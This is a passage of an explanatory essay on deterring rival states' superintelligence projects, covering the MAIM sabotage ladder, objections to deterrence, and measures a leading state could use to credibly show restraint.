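2. It secretly damages the project, for example by corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often.
3. It openly uses cyberattacks against data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. It bombs them.
5. It threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that the major AI powers are already in this situation. A state has reason to fear a rival that builds superintelligence, whether or not the rival can control it. AI projects are also hard to protect. A large underground data centre might take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and the whole project might cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but a hacker or a disloyal employee could still sabotage it.

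The threat can deter only if the state making it can see the developer's project and tell it apart from a data centre that only runs chatbots. The developer has to believe that the threatening state can see the project, can disable it, and is willing to risk the consequences. The developer also needs assurance that the other state will leave it alone if it holds back. Schelling thought every threat required such an assurance.

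Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to provide some of this information. An AI inspector might one day examine a site's code and report only whether the site was creating dangerous new models, which would protect the developer's secrets. They also want states to make clear in advance what each step of sabotage would mean, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a wider war. Finally, they propose placing large data centres far from cities to spare civilians if a rival attacks one.

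Covert sabotage is a poor deterrent. Training results are hard to predict, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as useful cover for an attacker. But a developer that blames a disappointing model on a software fault will probably just train it again, so the sabotage delays the project without giving the developer a reason to abandon it.

### Is superintelligence too vague and too valuable to deter?

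In November 2025 Lonergan argued that deterring a state from developing superintelligence would be very difficult. A government can't make a clear threat against a capability it can't define, and it has no reliable signs that a rival is close to a breakthrough. There may be no single moment when a project becomes dangerous. Even a state that built superintelligence might not manage to put it to military use.

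She also thought the prize might be too large for any threat to outweigh. Suppose a state would gain 10 from a breakthrough and lose 2 if its project were sabotaged. The state will go ahead unless it thinks sabotage is more than 83% likely to succeed. If the gain is 100, the threshold rises to 98%.

The original proposal partly answers these objections. Inspections could supply some of the missing signs, and successful sabotage can stop a project even if the threat of it did not. Lonergan herself accepts that a state might influence a rival by putting its power supplies, data centres and access to chips at risk. But these answers don't show when a state should act. A state that is unsure where the danger begins may attack a harmless project or wait until the dangerous one has succeeded. Lonergan thinks deterring particular uses of military AI would be easier than deterring its development.

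Another difficulty, according to Mueller, is that a state behind in the race might welcome an exchange of sabotage, because the leader would lose more if each side wrecked the other's best project. Retaliation is also hard to threaten if nobody can prove who carried out the attack.

Other RAND researchers prefer different approaches. Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, whether or not it wins the race.

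Resilience makes an attack less worthwhile, but it also undermines MAIM, which depends on each side being able to disable the other's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. Which approach is safer depends on what a rival fears. If it thinks that American AI threatens its survival, it may see the fortification of a data centre as a reason to attack before the work is finished.

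### Can a leader show that it won't threaten a rival's survival?

A state might instead try to convince its rivals that they have nothing to fear from its AI. In a 2025 article, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja wrote that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest reply in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) that a state could deliberately build such trust. They examine how the United States could show that it would not threaten other states' survival even if AI gave it the power to do so.

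A rival may attack because it expects changes in American leadership. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival holds back only if the chance that the United States will turn aggressive is no greater than *c*/*V*, where *c* is the harm a preventive war would do to the rival and *V* is the harm American domination would do to it. If *c* is 10 and *V* is 90, the limit is about 11%. Suppose the rival thinks each new president has a 6% chance of being aggressive and that none would later change course. It will wait if it expects one new president before the breakthrough, but if it expects two, the combined chance is nearly 12% and it will attack.

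A leader who plans domination also has more reason than a peaceful one to look restrained. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to either leader, and that the aggressive one also expects to gain 30 from domination later. The aggressive leader would give up as much as 40 to seem peaceful, and so would match any sacrifice that a peaceful leader would accept. Observers therefore could not use such a sacrifice to tell the two apart.

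A measure can still reassure a rival if it binds whoever adopts it. If the United States would lose 35 by breaking a promise, a leader who stood to gain 30 from domination might make the promise in order to avoid a war, but would then keep it. The rival would be safe even without learning which kind of leader it faced.

The table applies this reasoning to the main measures that Patell and Guest discuss.

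| Measure | Could a state planning domination copy it cheaply? | What would make it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Private diplomatic assurances | Yes | Very little, though talks can lead to stronger measures |
| Spending money now or in instalments | Yes, because it gains more than a peaceful state from avoiding war | Nothing, because the cost is the same whatever it does later |
| Publicly promising to respect other states' sovereignty | Yes, unless breaking the promise would be very damaging | A penalty larger than the gain from domination |
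| Appointing officials known for restraint | Yes, because it can replace them | Very little |
| Training AI systems to respect sovereignty | Yes, if it can retrain them or build others in secret | AI that reliably refuses such orders, and inspections that can rule out secret systems |
| Giving Congress more control over war and secret weapons | Partly, because it gives up some freedom but may find exceptions | Laws that cover brief and covert attacks |
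| Keeping valuable AI chips abroad as a pledge | Not if losing them would cost more than domination would gain | A host that can destroy the chips before anyone takes them back |
| Building weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks | Not if they make up most of its arsenal | Checks that nobody removes the limits or builds unrestricted weapons |
| Automatically shutting down key assets after a first strike | Not if the loss would exceed the gain | A trigger that neither side can fool |

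A public promise is weaker than it looks. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Other governments usually enforce promises by refusing to cooperate later, but a state that dominated them would have little need for their cooperation.

Laws would have to be worded carefully. A 2014 Senate bill would have required presidents to consult Congress about significant armed conflicts, which it defined as combat operations involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. That definition might not cover an AI-enabled first strike, which could be over in hours and involve no soldiers.

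Keeping chips abroad is more promising, because the United States could still use them remotely while the host country could destroy them. An aggressive American government would have to capture the chips and attack its rival at the same time. But if AI made the United States ten times richer, a pledge worth 5% of its wealth today would be worth only 0.5% then. Patell and Guest suggest pledging things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

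Weapons that fire only in response to an attack would need software that could identify who attacked first, and either side might try to deceive it. It would be simpler to program a missile to disable itself if it entered a particular country's airspace, because it would only have to track its location. The rival would still have to check that the program had not changed.

Patell and Guest call the last three measures in the table speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today. Some of the milder measures could also backfire. If the Pentagon announced special rules for secret weapons designed by AI, a rival might conclude that such weapons were close and become more willing to attack.

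Even so, a state may not need to remove all doubt. In the nuclear example, the declining state attacks if it sees more than a 4% chance that its rival will destroy it. Several weak measures that together lowered its estimate from 5% to 3% would prevent the attack. The measures might also need to last only until the weaker state developed similar AI.
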